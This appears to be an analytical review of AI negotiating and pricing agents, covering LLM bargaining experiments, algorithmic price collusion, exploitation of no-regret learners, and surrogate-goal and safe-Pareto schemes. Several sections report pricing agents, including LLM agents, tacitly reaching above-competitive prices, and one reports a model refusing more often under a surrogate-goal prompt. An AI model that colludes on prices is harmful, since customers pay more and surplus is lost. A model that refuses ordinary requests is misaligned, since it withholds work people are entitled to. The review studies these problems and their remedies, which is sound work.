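Both sides in the main set used the same model, so the split of the surplus shows whether a model does better as a buyer or as a seller. On average, the buyer got 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With one of Alibaba's Qwen models, the buyer got 91%.

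Qwen models are therefore easy to exploit as sellers but can be tough buyers. When the three companies' strongest models bargained with each other, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the surplus as a seller. Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer. A company that tests a model only as a buyer could easily overestimate how well it will sell.

The format of the talks also affected the split. With GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 42% to 51% when the agents could exchange only numbers. The two sides' patience, which was set by their instructions, mattered much more. It accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that Liang and Xu could trace to the features they varied.

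A principal could use this by telling its agent to act as if it lost nothing by waiting, even when delay would hurt the principal. Liang and Xu recommend setting the agent's patience separately from the principal's real losses from delay. But in their experiment, each agent's instructions gave the other side's patience as a fact. Pretended patience would work on a real counterpart only if they believed it, as with Schelling's commitments.

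### People bargaining with GPT-5.4

Many AI negotiators will face people, who may treat a machine differently than another person. In March 2026, Fu, Hanaki and Wang had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points, either with each other or with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026 (*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, 2026). The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses it, they make a counteroffer. If the first player refuses that, they make a final offer. Each refusal reduces the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%. Each person played ten rounds, switching roles at random.

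People offered 41.7 points on average to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They accepted 86.0% of offers below 50 from GPT-5.4 and 85.3% of those from people, so they were no more likely to refuse unfair offers from the machine. GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40, so the 86.0% figure is little evidence of how people would respond to much lower offers. Fu and colleagues mention a repeated ultimatum game, by Borthakur and others, in which people refused disadvantageous offers from AI more often than from people, so the similar acceptance rates may not hold in every setting.

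In a third version, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI agent had earned from someone else instead of their own earnings. Refusing an unfair offer from the AI could now reduce another participant's pay, and the share of such offers that people accepted rose to 97.6%. People's own offers to the AI hardly changed.

An agent normally earns money for a principal, so an experiment in which the machine's points are worthless may overstate how often people will refuse its offers. But the person who benefited in the Osaka experiment was another participant in the same room, and people may feel less sympathy for a company's shareholders.

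### When GPT-5.4 refuses

GPT-5.4 refused about as often as people did. It accepted 83% of people's offers below 50 points when its earnings were worthless and 81% when they could go to a person. But it was much better at reaching a deal after refusing. Only 1.9% of its negotiations ended without agreement when its earnings were worthless, and none did when they could go to a person, compared with 8.5% of negotiations between people. After refusing, it usually proposed 60 points for the person and 40 for itself, while people who had refused another person's offer proposed an average of only 27 for their counterpart.

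In both versions with the AI, nearly all of GPT-5.4's refusals left it worse off than accepting would have, even if the person took its counteroffer. By the time GPT-5.4 makes that counteroffer, the 40 points it asks for are worth only 16. A purely self-interested player in its position would accept any opening offer above 16, but GPT-5.4 often refused 24 or 30.

Fu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on every possible opening offer, 100 times each, to get its acceptance curve. The table uses some of those acceptance rates to calculate each side's expected gain. These gains are illustrative and are not results from the paper. The calculations assume that the person always accepts a counteroffer of 60, which is worth 36 by then, and that an offer of 40 is certain to succeed.

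| Offer to GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 accepts | Person's expected gain | GPT-5.4's expected gain | Surplus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 100% | 60.0 | 40.0 | 0% |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 | 37.6 | 1% |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 | 31.1 | 8% |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 | 24.7 | 18% |
| 24 | 30% | 48.0 | 18.4 | 34% |

A person who knew these numbers would offer about 38. GPT-5.4 can be pushed below an even split, but it refuses offers much below 38 often enough to make them unprofitable. If 40 is its fair point, as its own opening offers suggest, anyone offering less seems likely to gain a point or two at most. In that case, its refusals come close to the acceptance curve Yudkowsky proposed, although its instructions contained only the rules of the game.

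GPT-5.4 can safely accept reasonable terms after a refusal here because delay reduces a deal's value so much. A person who is refused loses at least 40% of what a later deal would have been worth. If making a second offer involved no loss, counterparts could exploit the same behaviour by opening low, as in the earlier 9:1 example.

### What deployed systems add

Companies already use automated negotiators. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and other vendors manage procurement talks for Boeing and BP. They also describe Project Deal, in which Anthropic's employees let Claude agents trade their real belongings. The more capable agents got higher prices when selling and paid less when buying.

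The worst failures in the experiments should be easy to prevent in practice, because Liang and Xu deliberately left out the safeguards that companies normally add, such as cost databases, approval rules and human sign-off. A few lines of code can stop an agent from accepting a contract that loses money, but it is harder to write code that detects when an agent has accepted $5,300 for a car that the buyer would have bought for $6,500.

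Agreement rates alone wouldn't show whether deployed agents refuse too little or too much, because a supplier that refuses may have had nothing to gain from a deal. To find out, a company would have to know its suppliers' costs or try different policies on similar suppliers.

### One deal or many

In a single deal, the best recent models with neutral instructions don't seem to end up refusing too little or too much. They almost always reach an agreement and avoid losing money, though they may waste time getting there. Weak models make deals they should refuse, and aggressive instructions can make a model lose deals it should have made. The choice of model, role and instructions largely determines whether a principal's agent is too soft or too stubborn.

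But a good result in a single deal is weak evidence of how an agent will do against counterparts that learn. At MIT, warm agents did well against opponents that had no memory of earlier talks. Since warm agents already accepted worse terms in the exercises with several issues, they might lose their advantage in a market where counterparts shared what they knew. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that repeated negotiations could change the results.

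The Osaka experiment gives a first indication of how learning affects offers and earnings. GPT-5.4 remembered nothing between rounds, so people playing against it faced the same policy each round. People who moved first lowered their offers by about one point per round on average, whether they played against GPT-5.4 or another person. Their earnings rose by about 0.7 points per round against GPT-5.4 but don't seem to have risen against other people, although the difference between the two trends is uncertain.

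So people learned to get more out of GPT-5.4. The acceptance curve suggests they would soon have reached a limit, since no offer in the table gives the first player more than 61.5 points. But they had only ten rounds and moved first in about half of them. A company's purchasing agent could make thousands of offers and also vary its arguments, while the people in Osaka exchanged only numbers.

A model's resistance to low offers may also disappear when its instructions change. GPT-5.4 received no advice on strategy. If a principal added "try hard to close the deal", the model might refuse less often at every offer level. The principal might not notice the problem, because the agreement rate would rise at first and offers would fall only later, once counterparts learned that the model would accept less.

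Principals can check for this before they deploy an agent. Fu and colleagues needed about 10,000 short queries to measure GPT-5.4's acceptance curve. A company could do the same with its own agent and instructions, calculate the most profitable offer for a counterpart that knew the curve, and repeat the test whenever the model or instructions change. It should also test the agent in longer conversations, because a counterpart that can argue may get a lower offer accepted than the curve predicts.

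## What does algorithmic pricing show about punishment and exploitable learners?

The people in Osaka had ten rounds to learn how GPT-5.4 responds, while pricing programs can have millions of rounds to learn. Economists have studied what these programs learn. When a seller's program responds to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price, the price war corresponds to failed talks, as in the chain-store example.

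The analogy has limits. A seller that posts a price isn't bargaining with each customer, and a customer who finds the price too high leaves. The program's pricing also serves to influence a rival, not the customer. And a price war reduces the sellers' profit without destroying the surplus, because customers pay less until the war ends.

### How programs respond to a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers that used pricing programs and had similar but not identical products. Each product cost $1 to make. If each seller chose its best price given the other's, both would charge about $1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge about $1.93. In each round, each program chose one of 15 prices at the same time as the other.

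The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table of 3,375 entries, and each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging a particular price after the sellers charged a particular pair of prices in the last round. After each round, the program adds the profit it just earned to its best estimate of the profit that will follow, and moves the entry it used 15% of the way towards that total. At first it chooses prices at random, but over time it more often chooses the price with the highest estimate.

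Nobody told the pricing programs to cooperate, and they couldn't communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they settled on prices that earned them more than they would have made by competing, on average 85% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. The share was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Programs with no memory of past prices gained little.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging $1.78, the other program responded by cutting its own price to about $1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The first cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced that program's long-run profit by 3 to 4% on average.

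The next table uses the same demand model to illustrate what a price war costs. It shows a seller's profit in one round per 100 potential customers.

| | Rival charges $1.78 | Rival charges $1.54 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges $1.78** | $32.30 | $19.40 |
| **Seller charges $1.54** | $35.00 | $25.00 |

When both sellers charge $1.54 for a round, each loses about 23% of its usual profit. But whatever its rival charges, a seller earns more in that round at $1.54 than if it kept its price at $1.78, whereas an agent that refuses $3 immediately loses $3. A seller's threat to answer a price cut is therefore easier to believe than an agent's threat to refuse a low offer. The sellers' difficulty is getting prices back up afterward.

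The programs never learned to punish a price cut forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that if punishment were permanent, a program still trying out random prices would sooner or later have set off an endless price war.

### Do the programs really deter undercutting?

A replication has cast doubt on the idea that these programs learn to punish. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs and also got high prices. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92% of the pairs. But when the researchers forced a program to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival responded with the same kind of price drop in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same point or cycle, so those programs return to high prices after any disturbance, whichever program caused it.

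Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best long-run plan against each program after it had stopped learning. A rival using that plan would earn 17.5% more on average than it did at the usual high prices. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the gain was 10.4%. Calvano and colleagues had concluded that nobody could gain much by exploiting a fully trained program. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the original test missed plans that keep deviating because it considered only one price change at a time. They think prices stay high because the programs stop experimenting before they find more profitable plans.

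The programs were also bad at recognising a rival that does punish. They were paired with an opponent that charged a high price until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it and lost its cooperation.

The programs' cooperation also didn't carry over to new partners. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. In the original experiment, switching partners also cut the programs' extra profits, from 85% to about 20% of the maximum, but they recovered much of the loss once they could learn again. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Q-learning sellers lock in high prices when they stop experimenting.

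An agent's retaliation against one bad offer therefore doesn't show that it deters exploitation. A company should search for the counterpart's best long-run plan, including plans that accept some retaliation, and test its agent against counterparts the agent didn't train with.

These experiments may be weak evidence about the software that companies use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing.

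### Petrol stations and online shops

German petrol stations must report every price change in real time, so rivals can watch them closely. AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied what then happened to the stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

No public record shows which stations use the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They counted a station as an adopter if its pricing changed in at least two of four ways within four weeks, for example if it began changing prices more often and responding faster to rivals. About 20% of stations met this test. Because a station might adopt software for reasons that also affect its margins, the researchers used adoption across its brand to predict whether it would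 adopt.

Adopting algorithmic pricing raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, and did not rise otherwise. In an earlier version of the paper, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that the increase began about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted, which would make sense if the programs need time to learn.

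Where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately. This removes most of the reward for cutting, because the cheaper station has only minutes to attract extra customers. The method partly guarantees this result, since it used faster responses as one of the signs of adoption. But that doesn't explain why stations became no more likely to follow price increases, or why margins rose.

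Prices can also rise without punishment if one seller reacts faster than another. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) found that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond to rivals automatically. Their data include allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers of these products.

Suppose two sellers have no costs. Each sells 10 units, minus 3 for every dollar it charges, plus 2 for every dollar its rival charges.

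| How they set prices | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at the same time | $2.50 and $2.50 | $18.75 and $18.75 |
| One chooses first, the other responds | $2.86 and $2.62 | $19.05 and $20.58 |

The slower seller charges more because it knows the faster one will raise its price in response. It also knows it can't gain much by undercutting a rival that will react at once. The faster seller is choosing its most profitable price in response, not punishing anyone. Both sellers gain, and their customers pay more.

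### What a no-regret learner overlooks

A learner has no regret if, over many rounds, it earns on average almost as much as it would have by repeating the single action that turned out best. This does not guarantee protection against exploitation, because the comparison holds the other side's behaviour fixed.

Suppose a proposer offers a learner $1 out of $10 every round. Accepting earns the learner $1 and refusing earns nothing, so by repeating the offer, the proposer can soon train a no-regret learner to accept almost every time. Refusing might have led the proposer to offer $5, but the learner's regret doesn't count better offers it never received.

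Many standard no-regret programs are also "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose the action with the best average result so far. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can use this weakness to overcharge them.

In their example, converted here to 600 rounds and dollar prices, an item is worth $25 to the buyer in half the rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in a quarter. A seller that charges a fixed price can earn at most $25 a round. Instead, the seller gives the item away for the first 300 rounds and then charges $100 a round for the other 300. The buyer learns separately for each value.

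| Value to the buyer | Items received free | Items bought at $100 | Buyer's total gain | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 150 | 50 | $0 | $5,000 |
| $50 | 75 | 75 | $0 | $7,500 |
| $100 | 75 | 75 | $7,500 | $7,500 |

When the item is worth $50, the buyer keeps paying $100 because buying still has the better record, thanks to the free rounds. By the last round its total gain has fallen to zero, which is what it would have earned by never buying, so it has no regret.

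The seller earns $20,000, compared with $15,000 at the best fixed price. If that fixed price had been $25, the buyer would have gained $15,000 instead of $7,500. By offering more options and timing the price increases carefully, the seller can take nearly all of the $30,000 the items are worth to the buyer, without knowing how often each value occurs. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several mean-based buyers competing for the same item.

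A rule against paying more than the item is worth would help only partly. Suppose the seller charges $50 for the first 200 rounds, then accepts either $50 or $25. A mean-based buyer that values the item at $100 keeps paying $50 to the end because that bid has the higher total payoff so far, and the seller still earns $17,500.

Braverman and colleagues propose a safer rule. The buyer also checks whether it would have done better by behaving as it does when the item is worth less to it. In the example with free items, the buyer that values the item at $50 would notice that it should have stopped buying when the $25 buyer did. In the long run, the seller can earn almost no more from a buyer with this rule than it would by charging its best fixed price.

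This matters in practice because many companies leave their bidding to software. Braverman and colleagues cite research finding that most advertisers' bids on Bing were consistent with no-regret learning.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies the same problem in other two-player games. Under mild conditions, a strategic player facing any no-regret learner can earn about as much as it would by publicly committing to a strategy first. In some games where the learner has three or more actions, the strategic player can earn even more against a mean-based learner.

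A learner can prevent this extra exploitation by having no swap regret, which means that for each action it used, no other action would have done much better in the same rounds. The strategic player then can't beat its commitment payoff. But this protects the learner little in an ultimatum game, where a proposer that can commit to offering $1 already gets nearly everything.

An exploiter may also not know enough to succeed. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that a player can't always learn how to steer a no-regret learner through repeated play, though it can under further assumptions about the learner's program.

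### Buyers who refuse good prices

A buyer can exploit a learning seller by refusing prices it could afford. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, consider online advertising exchanges, where one advertiser may buy thousands of slots a day from the same seller.

As an illustration, suppose each slot is worth $10 to the buyer and nothing to the seller. The seller tries a price of $8 for 50 rounds and $2 for another 50. For the remaining 900 rounds, it charges whichever price earned more.

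| | Buyer accepts every price below $10 | Buyer refuses $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's gain | $2,300 | $7,600 |
| Seller's gain | $7,700 | $1,900 |
| Surplus loss | 0% | 5% |

The buyer gives up $100 at first by refusing 50 deals and gains an extra $5,400 later. The seller's program had no regret, because $2 was the best price against a buyer that refused $8.

Amin and colleagues therefore measure the seller's loss by comparing its revenue with what it would have earned at the best fixed price from a buyer that didn't pretend. They prove that no pricing program can keep this loss small if the buyer is as patient as the seller. If the buyer cares much less than the seller about later rounds, the seller can learn good prices.

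A seller can also make pretending more expensive by testing each price for longer. In the example, it would have to test each price for 429 rounds, so that the buyer would lose $858 by refusing $8 and gain only $852 afterwards. The seller would then earn about $5,400, much more than $1,900 but well below the $8,000 it could have earned by charging $8 throughout. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) improves on this early work with a pricing program that deters buyers from refusing prices below their true value.

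### High prices without threats

Sellers can keep prices high without threatening each other or making mistakes. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), one seller uses a no-regret program and the other ignores its rival's prices. Each seller does about as well as it can given the other's program, yet prices end up far above the competitive level.

In a simple example, customers buy from the cheaper of two sellers and will pay up to $10. Neither seller has any costs, so ordinary competition would push the price close to zero. Seller B draws its price at random. It charges $10 for 37% of customers and between $3.68 and $10 for the rest, choosing lower prices more often. The chance that its price is above any amount *p* in that range is $3.68 / *p*.

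Seller A then earns about $3.68 per customer at any price from $3.68 to just under $10. By adjusting its draw slightly, B can make the highest of these prices the best one for A, and A's program will learn to charge it. A wins the customers for whom B charges $10, and B wins the rest. B also earns about $3.68 per customer, and customers pay $7.36 on average.

*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) objects to calling this collusion, because one of the two sellers is competing normally. This fits the standard proposed in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), under which a seller isn't colluding if its prices are roughly the best response to its market. In the example, A would meet that standard. B probably wouldn't, since it could win every customer by charging slightly less than A.

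Pricing agents built on language models can reach high prices without the long training that Q-learning needs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that such agents quickly and independently arrived at prices above the competitive level, partly because of concern about price wars. If an agent avoids cutting prices because it predicts retaliation, its rival may never have to retaliate.

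Seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions also substantially affected how high prices went, so a company could make its agent less competitive without intending to. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that earlier learning programs were hard to use in practice because they trained slowly and competitors might exploit them. Language models avoid these problems, which makes them more plausible as real pricing agents.

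### Who pays when nobody undercuts?

A pricing agent that discourages undercutting may benefit its principal and still do more harm than good overall. Suppose both sellers in Calvano and colleagues' demand model raise their prices from $1.47 to $1.78. For every 100 potential customers, the sellers together earn about $20 more and the customers lose about $27. The $7 difference is burned surplus, because only 83% of potential customers now buy, down from 94%. These figures are illustrative, but any principal that looks only at its own profit will overlook the same kind of loss.

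Customers may not notice when prices are above the competitive level. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) gives the example of a shopper who finds the same allergy medicine for $17, $14 and $13 on three websites. The shopper takes the $13 offer and feels that the search was worthwhile, though all three prices may be above that level.

Competition law often doesn't cover this harm. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that the law on collusion focuses on explicit agreements and permits tacit collusion, in which sellers reach the same outcome without an agreement. Clark and Ershov thought in 2023 that a company adopting pricing software on its own would not break competition law in most countries.

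Companies run a greater risk when they and their competitors use the same supplier of pricing software. Clark and Ershov describe "hub-and-spoke" arrangements, in which one program gathers data from competing companies and helps them coordinate. American authorities are pursuing RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the Justice Department has reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its RealPage case, and a federal court has let several states continue their own claims against RealPage and three landlords. A Justice Department official has told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the results go.

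PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reports that a federal court blocked part of New York's law on algorithmic rent-setting. Prices tailored to individuals raise a different concern. Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has asked Delta, Uber, Target and several other companies how they use personal data to set individual prices and workers' pay.

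A negotiating agent that refuses low offers under its own company's rule looks more like a tough seller than a member of a cartel. That may change if competing sellers use the same vendor's agent and it refuses the same offers for all of them. A buyer that one seller turns away then can't get a better deal elsewhere, so its disagreement payoff falls and each seller can demand more. Publishing a refusal rule makes it credible, but might also help sellers coordinate, because competitors can read the rule as easily as buyers can.

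Regulators could test agents before companies use them. Clark and Ershov suggest running agents in simulated markets and flagging any that respond to price cuts in order to keep prices high. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso show in their replication that a price cut alone is a poor test, because many programs react the same way to a price increase. They recommend also pairing agents with unfamiliar ones and calculating how much a rival could gain by exploiting them.

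They also found that separating programs that had trained together destroyed most of their coordination. A regulator might try to disrupt coordination this way by encouraging new competitors or requiring companies to retrain their programs. The benefit could be temporary, since Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to cooperate with new partners in less than a tenth of the time their original training took.

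## Can agents lose less when talks fail without inviting exploitation?

An agent could refuse more unfair offers without losing more overall if each failure destroyed less surplus. The obvious way to do this is a fallback that gives both sides something when talks fail. But if both sides lose less from failure, they also have less reason to avoid it.

Suppose two agents divide $10, and each is either tough or soft. When a tough agent meets a soft one, the tough agent gets $8 and the soft one gets $2. Two soft agents get $5 each, and two tough agents fail to agree. This game of Chicken has an equilibrium in which both agents are tough with the same probability.

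| Each side's payoff if talks fail | Chance that an agent is tough | Talks that fail | Each side's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | 36% | $3.20 |
| $1 | 75% | 56% | $2.75 |
| $2 | 100% | 100% | $2.00 |
| $4 | 100% | 100% | $4.00 |

A fallback worth $1 leaves both sides worse off because the talks fail more often. In this case, a fallback helps only if it gives each side more than $3.20, and then the talks always fail.

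An agent that refuses unfair offers at random has a similar problem, because its refusals deter less when a refused proposer still gets something. To deter an offer of $4 out of $10, the agent can accept it at most 83% of the time if a refused proposer gets nothing, but only 50% of the time if the proposer still gets $4. If the agent kept accepting 83% of the time in the second case, the proposer could expect $5.67 from the unfair offer, more than the $5 from a fair split.

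### Cheaper failure with the same incentives

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for ways to reduce the losses from failed talks without changing how anyone bargains. In their model, principals delegate a game to representatives and can't predict how they will play it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played the original game.

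In the main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. A country with an army can invade one without an army, so by default both commissions will send armies. If both also demand the desert, they fight a war.

The two governments can do better by telling their commissions to leave the armies at home but to treat conflicting demands as if they would still lead to war.

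| What the commissions do | Real payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions are told to use without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 and −3 | −3 and −3 | 1 and 1 |
| One demands, the other refrains | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both refrain | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices, but a clash now does no harm. In the equilibrium where each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

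The change is safe only if the commissions use the false payoff for a clash. If they used the real one, both would always demand the desert, and a country that would otherwise have got 2 would get only 1.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that representatives ignore any option that is worse than some alternative whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each government's instruction must also apply only if the other government gives a matching one. Otherwise, a government could gain by sending its army against an unarmed neighbour.

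### Simulated conflict and the refused car sale

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 plans, describes a similar arrangement called simulated conflict. Agents bargain as they would if failure led to war, but if the talks fail, they honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of a lottery for a disputed territory. Each side's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war, so the stronger side keeps its advantage.

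When a car sale is refused, both sides get nothing, so there is no winner to simulate. The principals would have to complete the sale anyway and decide how to divide the surplus. In the earlier example, a buyer who values the car at $8,000 makes a final offer of $5,800, and the seller's agent accepts 68% of the time. Suppose the principals trade at the fair price of $6,500 if the agent refuses.

Both principals do better than they would with no sale. But the buyer now expects about $1,975 from the low offer and only $1,500 from a fair one, and so would want an agent that makes low offers. Low offers stay unprofitable only if the fallback gives the buyer no more than about $18. The owner would then get $2,982 if the low offer is refused and only $800 if it is accepted, and so would want an agent that refuses more often.

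Each side therefore has to verify that the other's agent behaves as it would if a refusal ended the talks. A contract can guarantee the fallback price, and a checkable random draw can prove that the seller's agent followed its rule, but neither proves what the buyer's agent would have offered without the fallback.

### Selling the saved surplus to an outsider

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check by watching what the players do. The players first promise to turn each combination of moves in a "token game" into a particular real outcome. They then play the token game by writing down moves that have no effect in themselves. A court or the players' reputations can enforce the promise, and checking it doesn't require knowing how the players chose their moves.

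The new payoffs have to preserve the old incentives. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example in which two players of Chicken get 3 each if both give way and −9 each if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5. The players make promises, including promises to pay each other, that move every payoff halfway towards 5. They then get 4 each if both give way, −2 each if neither does, and 3 and 5 if only one does. They lose less when neither gives way, but giving way also yields more, so standing firm is no more tempting than before.

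This works because the players have an option they would normally never use that produces a larger total than any of their usual agreements. When two sides divide $10, every agreement uses the whole $10. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's results imply that in that case no token game can provide a safe improvement, even with payments between the players.

Their solution is to sell the saved surplus to an outsider in advance. The two sides always complete the deal, but if their talks would have failed, the outsider gets the entire surplus. The two sides split the outsider's payment equally whatever happens. Since each side still gets nothing more from a failure, its agent has no reason to bargain differently.

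In the earlier illustration where half of the counterparts were responsive, an agent on the acceptance curve refused about 1,430 of 10,000 final offers and burned about $14,300. An outsider who could predict this loss could pay up to $1.43 per deal in advance, or about 71 cents for each side.

The agents must not try to raise the price the outsider pays by making commitments before the sale, and the outsider must not influence the talks. The agents also shouldn't learn the price until the talks are over, because it could reveal how tough the outsider expects them to be. If the talks are about a car, somebody would have to measure the surplus, which the owner and the buyer both have a reason to understate once the outsider has paid.

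### Surrogate goals

If one side has threatened the other, failed talks can do more harm than just leaving them without a deal. Suppose a supplier threatens to spend $100 spreading rumours about a shop unless the shop pays more. The owner could give the shop's agent a surrogate goal, which is a goal that matters little to the owner and is meant to attract threats. For example, the agent might care about stopping people from burning money, and respond to "pay or I'll burn $100" exactly as it responds to the threat of rumours. The supplier can then get the same concessions by threatening to burn money instead. If the agent refuses and the supplier burns the money, the supplier still loses $100, but the shop loses nothing.

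According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

The supplier needs a reason to switch threats. DiGiovanni suggests that the agent treat burning $100 like a real threat that would cost the supplier slightly more than $100 to carry out. But *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) warns that a surrogate goal weakens the target's bargaining position if threats against the surrogate goal are more attractive than threats against the real one. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is.

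The surrogate goal should also be unrelated to the real one, or a single act could harm both. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* notes that even then, someone who wants to make the largest possible threat may threaten both goals.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tested whether language models can treat harmless threats like real ones. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tries to make a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory by threatening either to spread damaging rumours or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

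The researchers compared three main methods:

- **Prompting:** They told the model to treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained GPT-3.5 on example responses, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Scaffolding:** They split the task into three steps. The model first checks whether somebody is threatening to burn their own money. If so, it rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, and then it answers the rewritten version without any mention of surrogate goals.

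They also tried scaffolding with a model fine-tuned for the rewriting step.

The researchers sampled 20 responses for each scenario. They compared how often a model gave in to the harmless threat with how often the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one, and averaged the squared differences after correcting for sampling error. An average of 0.001 would mean a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, scaffolding was nearly as close, and prompting did much worse. Fine-tuning and scaffolding also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

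A surrogate goal shouldn't affect the agent's behaviour when nobody is making a threat. The researchers tested this in 1,216 situations where the model could prevent money from burning. Scaffolding changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. Prompting changed them by slightly more than 5 points if the model reasoned in writing first and by more than 10 if it didn't. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on tests of general ability, apparently because it refused to answer more often. The researchers favour scaffolding overall, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

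The models are about two to three years old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The models also needed detailed instructions to behave sensibly. Without them, some never gave in to any threat, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones.

More importantly, nobody in the experiment had to choose which threat to make. The results are good evidence that a designer can make a model respond to two threats in the same way, but they don't show whether a real supplier would choose the harmless one. The models were also limited to giving in or refusing. A real restaurant owner might answer rumours by publishing a rebuttal, and it isn't clear what the equivalent answer to burning money would be.

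### Does the counterpart have a reason to go along?

Even if an arrangement would benefit both sides, neither may have a reason to join it. DiGiovanni and colleagues study when each side would choose to join, assuming the principals bargain through programs that can read each other's code.

In one of their examples, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant may insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way.

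A renegotiation program keeps this demand but adds a fallback. If the demands clash and the other program proposes the same fallback, both switch to it. Otherwise, it sticks to its original demand. If the demands clash and both programs propose the third slot, each principal gets 1 instead of 0. If only one program proposes it, nothing changes. So adding the fallback can't hurt a principal, as long as counterparts don't bargain harder because of it. They seem to have no reason to, since the third slot gives them only what they would have got by giving in completely.

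The two sides might still insist on different fallbacks. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe improvements more common but tended to make agreeing on one harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program propose a set of fallbacks that depends on the other program. Under their assumptions, each side then gets at least as much as it would from the efficient outcome it likes least.

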